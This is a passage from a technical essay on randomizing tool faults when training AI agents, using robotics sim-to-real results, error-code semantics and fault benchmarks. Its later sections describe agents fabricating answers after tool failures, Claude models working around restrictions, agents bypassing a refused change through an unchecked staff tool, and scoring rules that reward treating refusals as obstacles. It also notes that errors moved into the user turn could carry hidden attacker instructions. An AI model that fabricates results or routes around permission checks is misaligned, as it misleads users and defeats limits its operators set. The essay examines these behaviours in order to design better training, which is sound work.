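Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits the probabilities to records from the real system before training begins. They prove that, given enough data and several other conditions, the method puts more than half of the probability on environments arbitrarily close to the real one. In a finite set, a probability of one half on the real environment would cut the bound to 2C, or 4 points, however many variants there are. One of their conditions is that the records include the situations in which the candidate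 environments behave differently. Ordinary logs of tool calls may not meet this condition for silent faults, which look like successes.

The theory concerns a single real environment, such as the one arm in the laboratory, while a deployed agent may meet a healthy booking service today and an overloaded one tomorrow. This difference works in the agent's favor. If each environment comes up at most k times as often in real use as in training, then by the same reasoning the average loss in real use is at most kC. If the two sets of probabilities match, k is 1 and the bound no longer depends on the number of variants. Neglecting a rare fault is then reasonable, provided that the fault really is as rare as training assumes and the score reflects the damage it does. But the designer has to know the operational profile to judge whether neglecting the fault is reasonable.

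Roboticists have also trained for objectives other than average performance across the simulated environments. He and Xu describe one method that trains for the share of environments where the robot performs worst, and another that trains the robot against an opponent that learns to push it off balance. They judge that the resulting caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

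*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps harm separate from reward. It requires the expected harm, such as the number of collisions, to stay below a fixed limit. An average over simulators can underestimate the real harm, so the method adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree about what happens next. Policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits on two physical robots. The penalty is the variance of the predicted next states, which is easy to compute for joint angles but has no obvious counterpart when one simulator returns an error message and another returns a truncated list.

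### Is the real environment in the set?

Zhou and colleagues' argument for randomizing tools depends on this condition, which almost certainly fails in its strict form for software. A provider can change its data format next month in a way no designer foresaw, and faults in real services can combine in more ways than anyone can list.

Robotics doesn't meet this condition either. A friction range may include the true friction, but a simulator with rigid parts and ideal gears does not match the real machine at any setting. He and Xu report that cloth, rope and other soft objects show the widest gap between simulation and reality. In one project they describe, a robot trained with randomized images and dynamics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% when folding diagonally and 47% when hanging the cloth up. They conclude that randomizing more heavily has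 narrowed this gap least. Transferring something other than a whole policy, such as demonstrations or a single flinging motion, has narrowed it more.

In practice, it is not enough for the randomized set to include the real system. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) found this with a simulated pendulum in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, where a second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for reality. Scores closer to zero are better. Without any measurements, training at the wrong mass and length scored −771, and training over a wide range that included the true values scored −749, which is statistically no better. Using ten short runs to estimate the mass and length, then training only at those estimates, raised the score to −344.

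The setting favors measurement, because the simulator could reproduce the target exactly once two numbers were set correctly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when no setting fits. They also note that the wide range may have needed longer training. They mention no memory in the policy, so it may have been unable to infer which pendulum it was controlling. The practical advice still applies to tools. A developer who can record how a booking service actually fails should do that before inventing many possible failures.

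### Can the agent see the state and undo its actions?

The theory assumes that the agent sees the full state and is uncertain only about which environment it is in. The flight agent breaks this assumption after a timeout, because it doesn't know whether the change went through. A robot with noisy sensors breaks it too, but the robot's error is usually a few millimeters, while the flight agent may be wrong about whether the customer has a ticket.

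The requirement that every state be reachable from every other fits a robot arm fairly well because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an arm can return to an earlier position in a short, constant time. To show that the requirement is necessary, they construct an example with M buttons. In each environment, one button leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the others lead to states that give none. The agent cannot go back after pressing a button, and it cannot tell beforehand which one is good. With 20 buttons, even the best policy chooses wrongly 19 times out of 20 and loses about 95% of the available reward. The gap grows in proportion to H, and memory doesn't help because the agent gets the information it needs only after it has chosen.

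Software has many steps that can't be undone, such as paying for a nonrefundable ticket or emailing the wrong customer. But so does robotics, where a bad action can break the machine. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a motorized cart to swing a hanging pole upright. Their first controller worked in a noiseless simulation. On the real cart, it kept switching the motor between −10 and +10 volts and broke a plastic wheel in under two seconds.

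### Do similar environments give similar results?

For infinite sets of environments, Chen and colleagues require the policy's value to change only gradually between environments close to the real one. They state this condition only for the trained policy, but their second example shows why the best achievable value must also change gradually for the argument to hold.

The agent chooses between two actions H times. The safe action always gives 1/2 point. The risky action gives less than 1/4 point in every environment but one, where it gives 1 point. There are 4H + 5 environments, or 405 when H = 100. Trying the risky action once loses more than 1/4 point in each of 404 environments, for a total loss of over 101 points, and can gain at most 50 points in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. This policy scores 50 in every environment, which is the best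 achievable score in 404 of them, but the exceptional environment offers 100. Because the policy's score is the same everywhere, its training results would not reveal the problem.

The loss is again proportional to H, even though the agent can undo everything, because one isolated environment is too rare to be worth testing for. An agent is in the same position if it has learned that unfamiliar backup tools are nearly always useless, but trying one now could save a whole day's bookings.

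A puck slides almost identically with a friction coefficient of 0.50 or 0.51, but a small change to a tool, such as renaming its "departure_date" field to "date", can make every previously successful call fail. Some properties of tools vary smoothly, such as the share of calls that time out, but for most faults it is unclear what it would mean for two versions of a tool to be close. Contact between solid objects causes similarly abrupt changes in robotics, since a foot that lands a moment late can make a robot stumble.

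### Does the policy have a memory?

Chen and colleagues' policies choose each action using the full history of the episode. Without that history, the agent could not identify its environment, and the loss could grow in proportion to H. The analogy carries over well here, because a language model normally reads the earlier calls and replies before each new call, so it has the evidence that a service has failed three times. Roboticists have also moved toward controllers that use history. He and Xu describe a humanoid robot controlled by a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The controller reads the recent history of observations and actions, and the robot walked outdoors and coped with disturbances without any change to the controller's weights.

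A model can have access to the history and still not use it well. The OpenAgent model that learned by imitation kept calling tools by memorized names after the names had changed. Training also has to include histories that contain useful information. ToolRL-DR trains on single calls, so the model can't learn to use one reply to predict the next.

Software also fits the theory better than robotics does because all the bounds Xu and Tran know of require a finite number of possible actions. A motor voltage can take any value in a range, whereas a tool call of limited length is a string from a finite alphabet, so there are finitely many possible calls. That number is enormous, but it doesn't appear in the upper bounds for finite sets of environments.

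The remaining assumption, that training finds the policy that performs best on average across the randomized environments, is doubtful in both fields. In the NoisyAgent experiments, agents trained with noise in every attempt succeeded less often under noise than agents trained without it. If the training and test noise were similar, training that found the best policy could not have produced that result.

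### What robots achieve without the guarantee

All these results concern the worst case. When a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the method may still work, as it has in many robot experiments. After the accident with the wheel, Xu and Tran smoothed the motor commands, randomized the physical parameters that most affected the simulation, and gradually widened their ranges. The new controller swung the pole up in all their experiments, although the actions were continuous and the cart could break.

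*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports even clearer support. Robots trained on clean simulated data did poorly in the real world, while robots trained with all five kinds of variation (background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position) did best. For backgrounds and camera positions, drawing new values for every frame raised real-world success by roughly 3 to 8% over drawing them once per episode. The theory assumes one draw per episode, so domain randomization can work even when that assumption doesn't hold.

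*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) provides the most thorough counterexample. The team trained policies in simulation, without randomization, to make a four-legged robot, the Laikago, trot and pace (a gait in which both legs on one side swing together). The policies walked on the real robot at the first attempt, although an earlier team had found that policies for the same robot and similar gaits did not transfer directly. The trotting robot stayed upright with 10 kg of bricks on its back and with 16 milliseconds of delay added to a system whose normal delay was under 4 milliseconds.

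To find the reason, they changed two design choices to resemble the earlier work. One version no longer received the speed of its body, and another had much stiffer motor control. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance each policy survived in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | On the real robot |
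|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | Walks |
| Pace, no body speed | 18 | 12 | 22 | Fails |
| Pace, no body speed, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | Fails |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | Walks |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 | 17 | 18 | Fails |
| Trot, stiff motors, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | Fails |

Randomization made the policies much more tolerant of delay but, on average, less tolerant of extra weight and pushes, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. It did not make either bad design work. With the good design, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings.

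Randomization did help when it targeted a real weakness. Policies trained without it failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. Randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, produced a policy that coped with a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Delay was also among the quantities that mattered most in Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing task.

The study covers one robot and fairly gentle gaits, and only one policy per gait was tested for robustness on the hardware. The network also had no memory, so it could not have used randomization in the way the theory requires. A policy that can't identify its environment must use the same compromise behavior in all of them, which may explain some of the lost speed. Xie and colleagues note that robots with memory have needed randomized terrain to learn to adapt.

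The pacing robot fell sideways because it had no information about its body speed and so couldn't correct itself, and training with sideways pushes didn't help. A software agent with no tool for looking up a booking has a similar problem after a timeout. Practice with thousands of simulated timeouts can teach it to be careful, but it needs a lookup tool to find out whether the customer has a ticket.

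Xie and colleagues recommend first finding out which parameters a policy is sensitive to, and randomizing only those. An agent developer can begin the same way, by injecting one fault at a time into an existing agent and measuring how much its success rate drops.

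## Choosing what to vary when faults have no natural scale

Once injecting one fault at a time has shown which faults hurt an agent, the designer has to decide how to vary them. Roboticists rely on similar parameter values having similar effects, a property that software often lacks. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's friction from a continuous interval during training. A laboratory friction of 0.73 may never have come up, but values just above and below it did. The puck slides almost equally far at those values, so nearly the same push works, and the arm can correct the remaining error with its next push.

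The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the everyday version of this reasoning in a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, people try it on the smallest and the largest, and if both go well, they trust it for every nail in between. Dijkstra thought this habit was dangerous with computers. He pointed out that Q and W are next to each other on a typewriter, but no keystroke gives a mixture of the two.

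The status codes 429 (too many requests) and 403 (forbidden) cannot be blended either. The HTTP Working Group's standard for web requests lets a server add a "Retry-After" value to a 429 to state how long to wait. The codes numbered between 403 and 429 report unrelated problems, so an agent that has learned to wait after a 429 and stop after a 403 cannot interpolate to work out how to handle them.

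Even a single error code can require opposite actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a table of how the software that runs a language model's calls should respond to errors. After a 401 or 403, the software may renew the credentials once and must otherwise stop. After a 429 that states a wait of a minute or less, it should wait and retry. But if the 429 means that the customer has used up a daily or weekly allowance, it should never retry.

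Dijkstra claimed that no useful measure of distance in computing ensures that small changes have small effects, and gave a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). Suppose that changing one of n bits in a memory moves the stored value by at most 1. At most n such changes turn any memory state into any other, so no two values can be more than n apart. But ten bits can store the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so some single-bit change must move the value by more than 100. Status codes have the same limitation, because any two of them differ by at most three digits, however different the responses they require.

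In practice, programs are often less fragile than this suggests. *Correctness Attraction* (2016) disturbed ten programs while they were running, in about 2.9 million executions, and the programs often still reached the correct result. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a program will absorb it.

### Settings that do have a scale

Some tool properties do vary continuously, including delay, error rate, the share of a result that is missing and the age of the data. Designers can sometimes take realistic ranges from measurements. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) served test pages to commercial AI search services and logged every request. One service read only the first half-megabyte of a page without telling the user. After a page changed, some services' answers could still reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more.

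A continuous setting can still have an abrupt effect. If a tool has a 10-second limit, a delay of 9.9 seconds gives the same answer as a delay of 2 seconds, but a delay of 10.1 seconds gives no answer. If an airline changed a price half an hour ago, a copy of the price saved 29 minutes ago is correct and one saved 31 minutes ago is wrong.

Averaging smooths out these jumps. When delays vary from call to call, a slightly longer average delay pushes only slightly more calls over the limit. Raising an error rate also has a gradual effect, whatever the error is. If each call fails independently with probability q and the agent tries at most twice, both attempts fail with probability q². At error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent therefore fails 1%, 4% and 9% of the time. This is why NoisyAgent's schedule could gradually raise the frequency of faults whose types have no order.

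The right response can also change partway along a scale. Waiting 30 seconds after a rate limit is worth it for most tasks, but waiting a week is not. An agent's behavior in practice with waits of up to a minute is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with longer ones. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that none of the search services they tested acted on the stated wait.

The hammer test can fail even on a fault with a proper scale, such as truncation. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) replaced the same tool results in the same tasks with one of three replies and counted fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported answers that the agent presented as fact. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, about 20% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. Truncation runs from a complete result to an empty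 one, so the risk of fabrication is highest somewhere between the two. OpenAI's training for its robot hand automatically widened the ranges of variation after the hand succeeded at their limits, a rule that could miss a problem that is worst in the middle of a range.

What an error means, how data is formatted and which value is wrong have no natural scale. For example, no field name is halfway between "departure_date" and "date". A price can be 20% or 60% too high, but nothing lies between a wrong price and a wrong departure airport.

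### Three candidate distances between faults

The smoothness condition in the theory of domain randomization requires similar environments to give similar results. To apply it to faults, a designer needs a way to measure how similar two faults are.

The difference in text is the easiest to compute, but it can group faults that need different responses. Among the messages that Zhou and colleagues injected, those for a rate limit and for rejected credentials both contain the words "The provider rejected the call because the", while those for a timeout and a server error both mention "the remote endpoint". Text difference therefore pairs the rate limit with the rejected credentials. Yet for a harmless lookup, waiting and trying again can fix a rate limit, a timeout or a server error, but not rejected credentials.

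The models' behavior followed the wording of the errors more closely than the remedy. OpenAI's o4-mini recovered from fewer than one in ten rate limits and credential errors, but from about six in ten timeouts and server errors. Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between error types as small relative to those between models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Rate limits and credential errors share a meaning as well as words, since in both cases the provider refused the call, so o4-mini may have responded to the meaning. The test also gave no credit for waiting, so some of o4-mini's low scores may reflect sensible restraint.

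Text difference breaks down completely for silent faults, since a truncated list of flights can look exactly like a complete one.

Faults could also be compared by their distance inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, and two faults might count as close if their lists are close. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers at the end of each tool call and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to separate correct calls from incorrect ones. They trained the probes on some types of mistake, such as missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tools. In many models, the probe rated a randomly chosen wrong call as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on models with 70 billion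 parameters did 5 to 10 points better than those on models with about 8 billion.

Different mistakes thus seem to share an internal feature that amounts to "this call is wrong". If tool faults share one too, an agent that notices one explicit error should notice others. But the agent should wait after a 429 and stop after a 403, and it cannot choose between these responses using a feature common to both errors. The study also examined the models' own mistakes rather than tool faults, and a distance between faults based on internal features changes with the model and the layer.

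The remaining candidate compares results directly. Let V<sub>f</sub>(π) be the average reward that policy π collects under fault f. The distance between faults f and g is then

$$d_\pi(f,g)=\left|V_f(\pi)-V_g(\pi)\right|$$

This distance satisfies the smoothness condition automatically because it is the change in value. However, it cannot be used to predict the effect of an untried fault, since computing it requires running the policy under that fault.

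It can also call opposite faults identical. Suppose the right response earns 1 point and the wrong one 0, and a policy flips a coin between retrying and stopping. It averages half a point after a short rate limit and half a point after a refusal, so the distance is zero. Taking the largest difference over all policies solves this:

$$d(f,g)=\max_{\pi}\left|V_f(\pi)-V_g(\pi)\right|$$

A policy that always waits and retries scores 1 after the rate limit and 0 after the refusal, so the distance is now 1. But someone had to decide the right response to each fault before computing these scores. The third distance therefore restores smoothness only by using the answers that smoothness was supposed to provide. It is still useful for bookkeeping, because once a designer has written down the right responses, faults at a distance near zero can share a case.

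### A law that assumes smoothness

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, treat tool faults as a disturbance whose effects grow gradually. They summarize an agent by an efficiency score,

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\mathrm{RR}}{1+\lambda C}$$

where RR is the share of tasks the agent completes despite faults, C is its cost in tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.5. Their law predicts the expected recovery regret (ERR), which is the extra loss compared with the best possible recovery policy:

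$$\mathrm{ERR}\approx\frac{1-\mathrm{ES}}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount factor γ is 0.9, so the predicted regret is ten times 1 minus the efficiency. The experiments covered four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with several recovery methods and 200 runs per setting. An agent with no recovery method had an efficiency of 0.312, a predicted regret of 6.88 and an observed regret of 7.17. The best method had an efficiency of 0.814, a predicted regret of 1.86 and an observed regret of 1.87. All the main predictions were within 5% of the observed values.

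Some of this agreement follows from the definitions, because the loss counts failures and cost while the efficiency score counts successes and cost. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say they measure regret against the best method they tested, which should give that method a regret of zero, but the lowest observed regret they report is 1.87. If every observed value includes the same offset, the differences between methods are still meaningful. The worst and best methods differ by 5.30 in observed regret and 5.02 in predicted regret.

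The derivation assumes that the loss is Lipschitz-continuous in the perturbation, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the perturbation. That fits a reply that grows slightly longer and uses slightly more tokens, but not a delay that crosses the time limit, because the loss adds a full point whenever a step ends in an unresolved failure. For a timeout and a renamed field, the assumption has no clear meaning until someone defines the distance between them. The law is easier to defend as a statement about averages, which is how Vuddanti and Chittiprolu present it, because average loss can vary smoothly with the frequency of faults.

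Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also assume that perturbations are stationary, meaning that fault probabilities stay the same over time. A service that loses 5% of calls all week fits this assumption, but a provider that renames a field on Wednesday violates it. They note that in the second case regret rises while the efficiency score stays the same. The law somewhat underestimated regret on live weather, travel and finance services.

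A more basic limitation for choosing what to vary is that the law's efficiency score comes from running the agent under the faults in question, so a score measured under timeouts doesn't predict how the agent will handle renamed fields.

### Evidence that faults differ in kind

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault per trial. The fault was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently corrupted value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. These judgments matched a human's in 86% of the trials both coded.

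Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values as problems in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms.

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with that figure rather than 100%.

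| Fault | Treated as a problem (%) | Same end state (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8 | 60.4 | 0.6 |

No single ordering from mild to severe fits all three columns, because each groups the faults differently. Corrupted values stand out in how often agents notice them, and missing tools in how often agents recover. Timeouts and corrupted values add similar numbers of extra steps, but both also struck earlier in the task, which may partly explain the similarity. The normal recovery rate for corrupted values is less reassuring than it looks, because the fault left the underlying data intact and the wrong number could still reach the user.

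Kaynar and colleagues found a similar divide with RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Fabrication ranged from 6% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across fault types, it ranged from 6.1% for a locked database to 38.3% for truncated data. Agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs when the operating system denied permission.

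Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault type matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so about 90% came from other sources, such as the task and chance. Their published rates imply that roughly nine tenths of the fault type's share comes from the contrast between truncated data and the other eight faults. Among those eight, fabrication varied only from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than among the four models. The result is good evidence for a sharp division between data that looks valid and a visible failure, but weak evidence for nine separate kinds of fault.

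The same division applies to remedies, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after denied permission but went from 38% to 40% after truncated data. Kraishan asked one pair of models to check every result, and they noticed corrupted values no more often than before.

The two studies give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan's reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, while removing written reasoning from Kaynar and colleagues' agents raised their fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same model works. Reasoning before acting may therefore help a given agent even if training for longer reasoning doesn't make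 it more likely to detect tool faults.

### What pretraining may supply

Robots generalize between friction values because physics is mostly continuous, but language models may generalize for another reason. Before agent training, they are pretrained on enormous amounts of text, including manuals for web services and programmers' discussions of error codes. A model may therefore interpret "forbidden" correctly and respond sensibly to a message that never appeared in its agent training. The high detection rates for three quite different explicit errors fit this account, as do the improvements Zhou and colleagues' randomized model showed on runtime errors left out of its training.

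A correct response could also come from a memorized link between a phrase and an action. Changing the wording while keeping the meaning is one way to distinguish this from understanding. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) did this with timeouts and idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The agent had to reuse the valid key and ignore an extra one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key", although the rules were identical. Two other models in the family, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40. Luna was evidently following the wording, while the results for Sol and Terra are at least consistent with understanding.

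The converse test changes the meaning of an error but keeps its wording. An agent that understands a 429 will wait if the message includes a 30-second delay and stop if the message shows that the weekly allowance is used up, while one that has memorized "429 means retry" will try again in both cases.

A stricter test uses codes that no model can have seen before. The tool's description might define E17 as a seat map that unlocks within a minute and E18 as a fare that is closed to changes. If the tester swaps the definitions and the agent's actions swap too, the agent is using the definitions. Lv and colleagues ran a similar test with random tool names, and the agent trained by imitation did badly on it.

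Silent faults produce no error message, so even a perfect understanding of error messages would not help. The agent can catch these faults only by comparing the result with something else it knows, for example that a car's fuel level cannot exceed its tank's capacity.

### Which settings get a range and which get separate cases

For each setting, a designer can check whether intermediate values exist and whether the right response stays the same across the whole range. If both hold, the setting can vary at random over that range. If the right response changes at some point, the range needs to be split there, with plenty of training examples on both sides. A setting without intermediate values needs a list of separate cases.

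| Setting | How to vary it | Where to split or what to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Range | At the tool's time limit |
| Error rate | Range for each fault | No split, but include zero |
| Stated wait after a rate limit | Range | Where waiting no longer serves the user |
| Share of a result that is missing | Range | Treat empty results as their own case |
| Age of data | Range | When the underlying fact changes |
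| Size of a numerical error | Range | Where the value becomes impossible |
| Meaning of an error | Separate cases | One for each right response |
| Data format | Separate cases | One for each change the agent must adapt to |
| Which value is wrong | Separate cases | One for each role the value plays in the task |

Before training, it is worth testing the existing agent at several points along each range, not only at the ends. If it does worst in the middle, as the results on partial data suggest it may, more of the training examples should come from that part of the range.

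Two explicit errors belong in the same case when they give the agent the same information and call for the same response. Ten phrasings of "permission denied" are one case, while a 429 with a short wait and a 429 for an exhausted quota are two. Varying the phrasing within each case, and reusing phrases across cases where real services do, makes it harder for the agent to succeed by memorizing words. Frequency does have a scale, so the designer can also vary how often each case occurs from one episode to the next.

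## Deciding whether the agent should ignore, work around or obey a tool's response

To sort faults by the right response, the designer has to know what that response is. Roboticists rarely have to work this out when they randomize friction, because the goal stays the same. A puck, for example, should reach the same target at every friction value. But a tool's reply can change what the agent should do next, or even whether it should continue with the task.

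### Jakobi's rule for what to vary

The oldest theory of randomized simulators addresses the related problem of how to stop a robot from relying on things that exist only in the simulator. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) evolved robot controllers, favoring those that scored well over several simulated trials. He divided the simulator into two parts. The base set consists of interactions that also occur in reality and that a controller may safely use, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The implementation aspects are artifacts of the simulator, which include everything else the programmer had to fill in to make the simulation run.

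Under Jakobi's rule, the programmer varies each artifact so much from trial to trial that no controller relying on it can consistently score well. The programmer varies the base set only slightly, by about as much as they think the model may be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate the model's errors.

In one of Jakobi's experiments, a robot drove through a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn toward that side. Jakobi's program moved the simulated robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall, without modeling the junction itself. At this point the real robot would have an opening behind it, but the simulated one had more wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable, setting them to their maximum in some trials, low in others and random in others.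 The controllers that still scored reliably also worked robustly on the real robot.

Two of his warnings apply directly to tools. The first is that noise has to change between trials. In earlier experiments, the simulator had added the same excess noise to every trial, and the controllers evolved to exploit it and failed on the real robot. The second is that identifying the artifacts is, in his view, the hardest part of the method, since most are accidental.

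*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (Tobin, Biewald and colleagues, 2017) traces domain randomization back to this idea and describes it as randomizing the "non-essential aspects" of a simulator. Jakobi's maze shows how to tell what is essential. His program randomized both the corridor's width and the side of the light in each trial, but only the side of the light changed the correct turn. A good controller therefore has to remember the side and work at any width. A designer can test any feature of a tool's reply in the same way, by changing it and checking whether the right action changes too.

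### Wording, delivery and meaning

Under this test, the order of the fields in a reply, the request number and the wording of an error are usually noise, so they can vary freely. Information about whether the call took effect, whether a later attempt could succeed and whether the agent has permission usually isn't noise.

Randomizing the meaning of a tool's response would be harmful for the same reason that randomizing artifacts helps. If "permission denied" disappears on the next call in half of the training episodes, the message no longer reliably predicts what will work, and the agent learns to disregard it, as Jakobi's robot learned to disregard the false wall.

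Fault injectors can also introduce accidental patterns. An agent trained on AgentRobustBench's runtime errors, which always occur on the first call, could learn to expect the first call to fail and the second to work. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train agents on customer-service tasks with random tool failures, but allow at most two in a row on the same tool. The third call therefore always gets through unless the program has blocked the tool for the whole episode. An agent could learn to try exactly three times, although no real service follows such a rule. Drawing a new limit for each episode would remove the pattern.

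The way an error reaches the model can matter as much as its text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In its synthetic tasks, the agent had just called a read-only tool and received an error. If the failure was temporary, the right action was to repeat the call; if it was fixable, to correct the value named in the error; and if it was hopeless, to tell the user.

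Software normally puts an error in the tool's own message. When a temporary failure was reported that way, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then deleted the failed call and restated its error in a note within the user's message, and the same five models almost always acted correctly. A note that gave no advice on what to do still improved the next action in five of the six.

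But deleting the failed call could also keep an agent from stopping. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of hopeless errors when they arrived in the usual way. It stopped after only 2% when the failed call was deleted and the user's message contained a note with the error and advice to tell the user. When the failed call was kept and the same note followed in a new user turn, it stopped every time. A smaller Llama model did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again."

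These results concern the next action in artificial conversations. Most of the comparisons also included advice, so they measure how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors. Still, they show that an agent may have learned to respond to only one form of delivery, so training and testing should include every form that real software uses. However, text from a tool should not appear as an ordinary request from the user, because a message's position tells the model who wrote it. Woo and colleagues point out that moving an error into the user's turn gives it more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in the error.

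### Which response calls for which action

For the flight-booking agent, a table of correct actions might start like this:

| What the tool returns | Right first action | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit with a one-minute wait | Retry later | If the wait is too long for the task, use another permitted tool or report the delay |
| Server error on a flight search | Retry later | If the error persists, use another search tool |
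| Expired login | Re-authenticate once with credentials the user has supplied | If the new login fails, ask the user |
| Notice that a search tool has shut down | Use another tool | If no other tool can do the job, stop and report |
| Timeout on a payment | Verify first | If there is no way to check, ask the user before paying again |
| Two bookings under the same name | Ask the user | If the request already identifies one, continue with it |
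| Permission denied for a basic-economy change | Stop and report | If the rules allow an alternative, offer it |

Persistence changes the answer because each failure is evidence about the next attempt. Suppose that 80% of server errors are temporary and 20% permanent, and that a retry during a temporary fault works half the time. After three failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

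$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5^3}=\frac{2}{3}$$

After five it is about 89%. An agent should therefore retry an ordinary search a few times and then switch tools. Training can teach this only if it includes both temporary and lasting faults. When a tool clearly refuses a request, the agent doesn't need this calculation, because the first reply already contains the answer.

Whether an agent may switch tools depends on what it is permitted to do. Using a second search tool to find a flight when the first is down is good recovery, but if the booking tool refuses to change a basic-economy ticket, making the change through a staff tool that lacks the check is a violation. A score based only on whether the task got done would be the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked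 around restrictions instead of stopping.

To teach the difference, a designer can put a forbidden route into the simulator and penalize the agent for using it. The airline's rules could allow a staff tool as a backup in one episode and forbid it in another. The agent then has to read the rules, because it can't tell from the tool's name whether the tool is allowed.

### Should an agent retry after "unauthorized"?

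AgentRobustBench groups HTTP errors 401 (not authenticated) and 403 (forbidden) as one temporary error, and rewards the agent for retrying but not for giving up. Its list of errors names both codes, but the test injects only a 401, with the message "the supplied credentials are invalid or expired", so the agent never receives an outright refusal.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding a retry here, since an agent that abandons a task at the first 401 would be tiresome to use. Many services issue logins that expire after a short time, and the software around an agent can renew one between calls without telling the model, so the same call may succeed on a second try. The bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite for this error also describes a technical fault, a missing header, rather than a decision to deny access.

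One reason not to ignore an expired-login message is that the same credentials will fail again unless something has renewed the login. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has to add a lunch to a calendar, and its tools include one called "GetUserToken". After an expired login, fetching a new token would be the sensible next step. But the answer key expects the calendar entry with the old token, so a model that fetched a new one first would apparently score zero.

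Woo and colleagues make the opposite choice. Their software classifies errors by keywords and counts "Unauthorized" as something the agent can't fix. Given the message from AgentRobustBench, it would advise the model to tell the user what happened. An agent that followed this advice would fail the benchmark. Neither rule fits every 401, since the right action depends on whether a fresh login is available.

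Retrying makes less sense after a 403, which may mark a boundary that someone set on purpose. Repeating the forbidden call is usually harmless, but an agent rewarded for treating refusals as obstacles may go on to try someone else's credentials or a less protected tool. ToolRL-DR's shift toward retrying earns credit under this rule, even though the model never trained on these errors. A developer who used the same rule as a training reward would directly teach the agent to treat refusals as obstacles.

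Scoring the two codes separately would be better. After an expired login, an agent would get full credit for renewing the login with the means it has been given and repeating the call. If it has no such means, it should ask the user. After a 403, it would get credit for reporting the refusal and lose credit for reaching the same result by a forbidden route.

### When every training task has a solution

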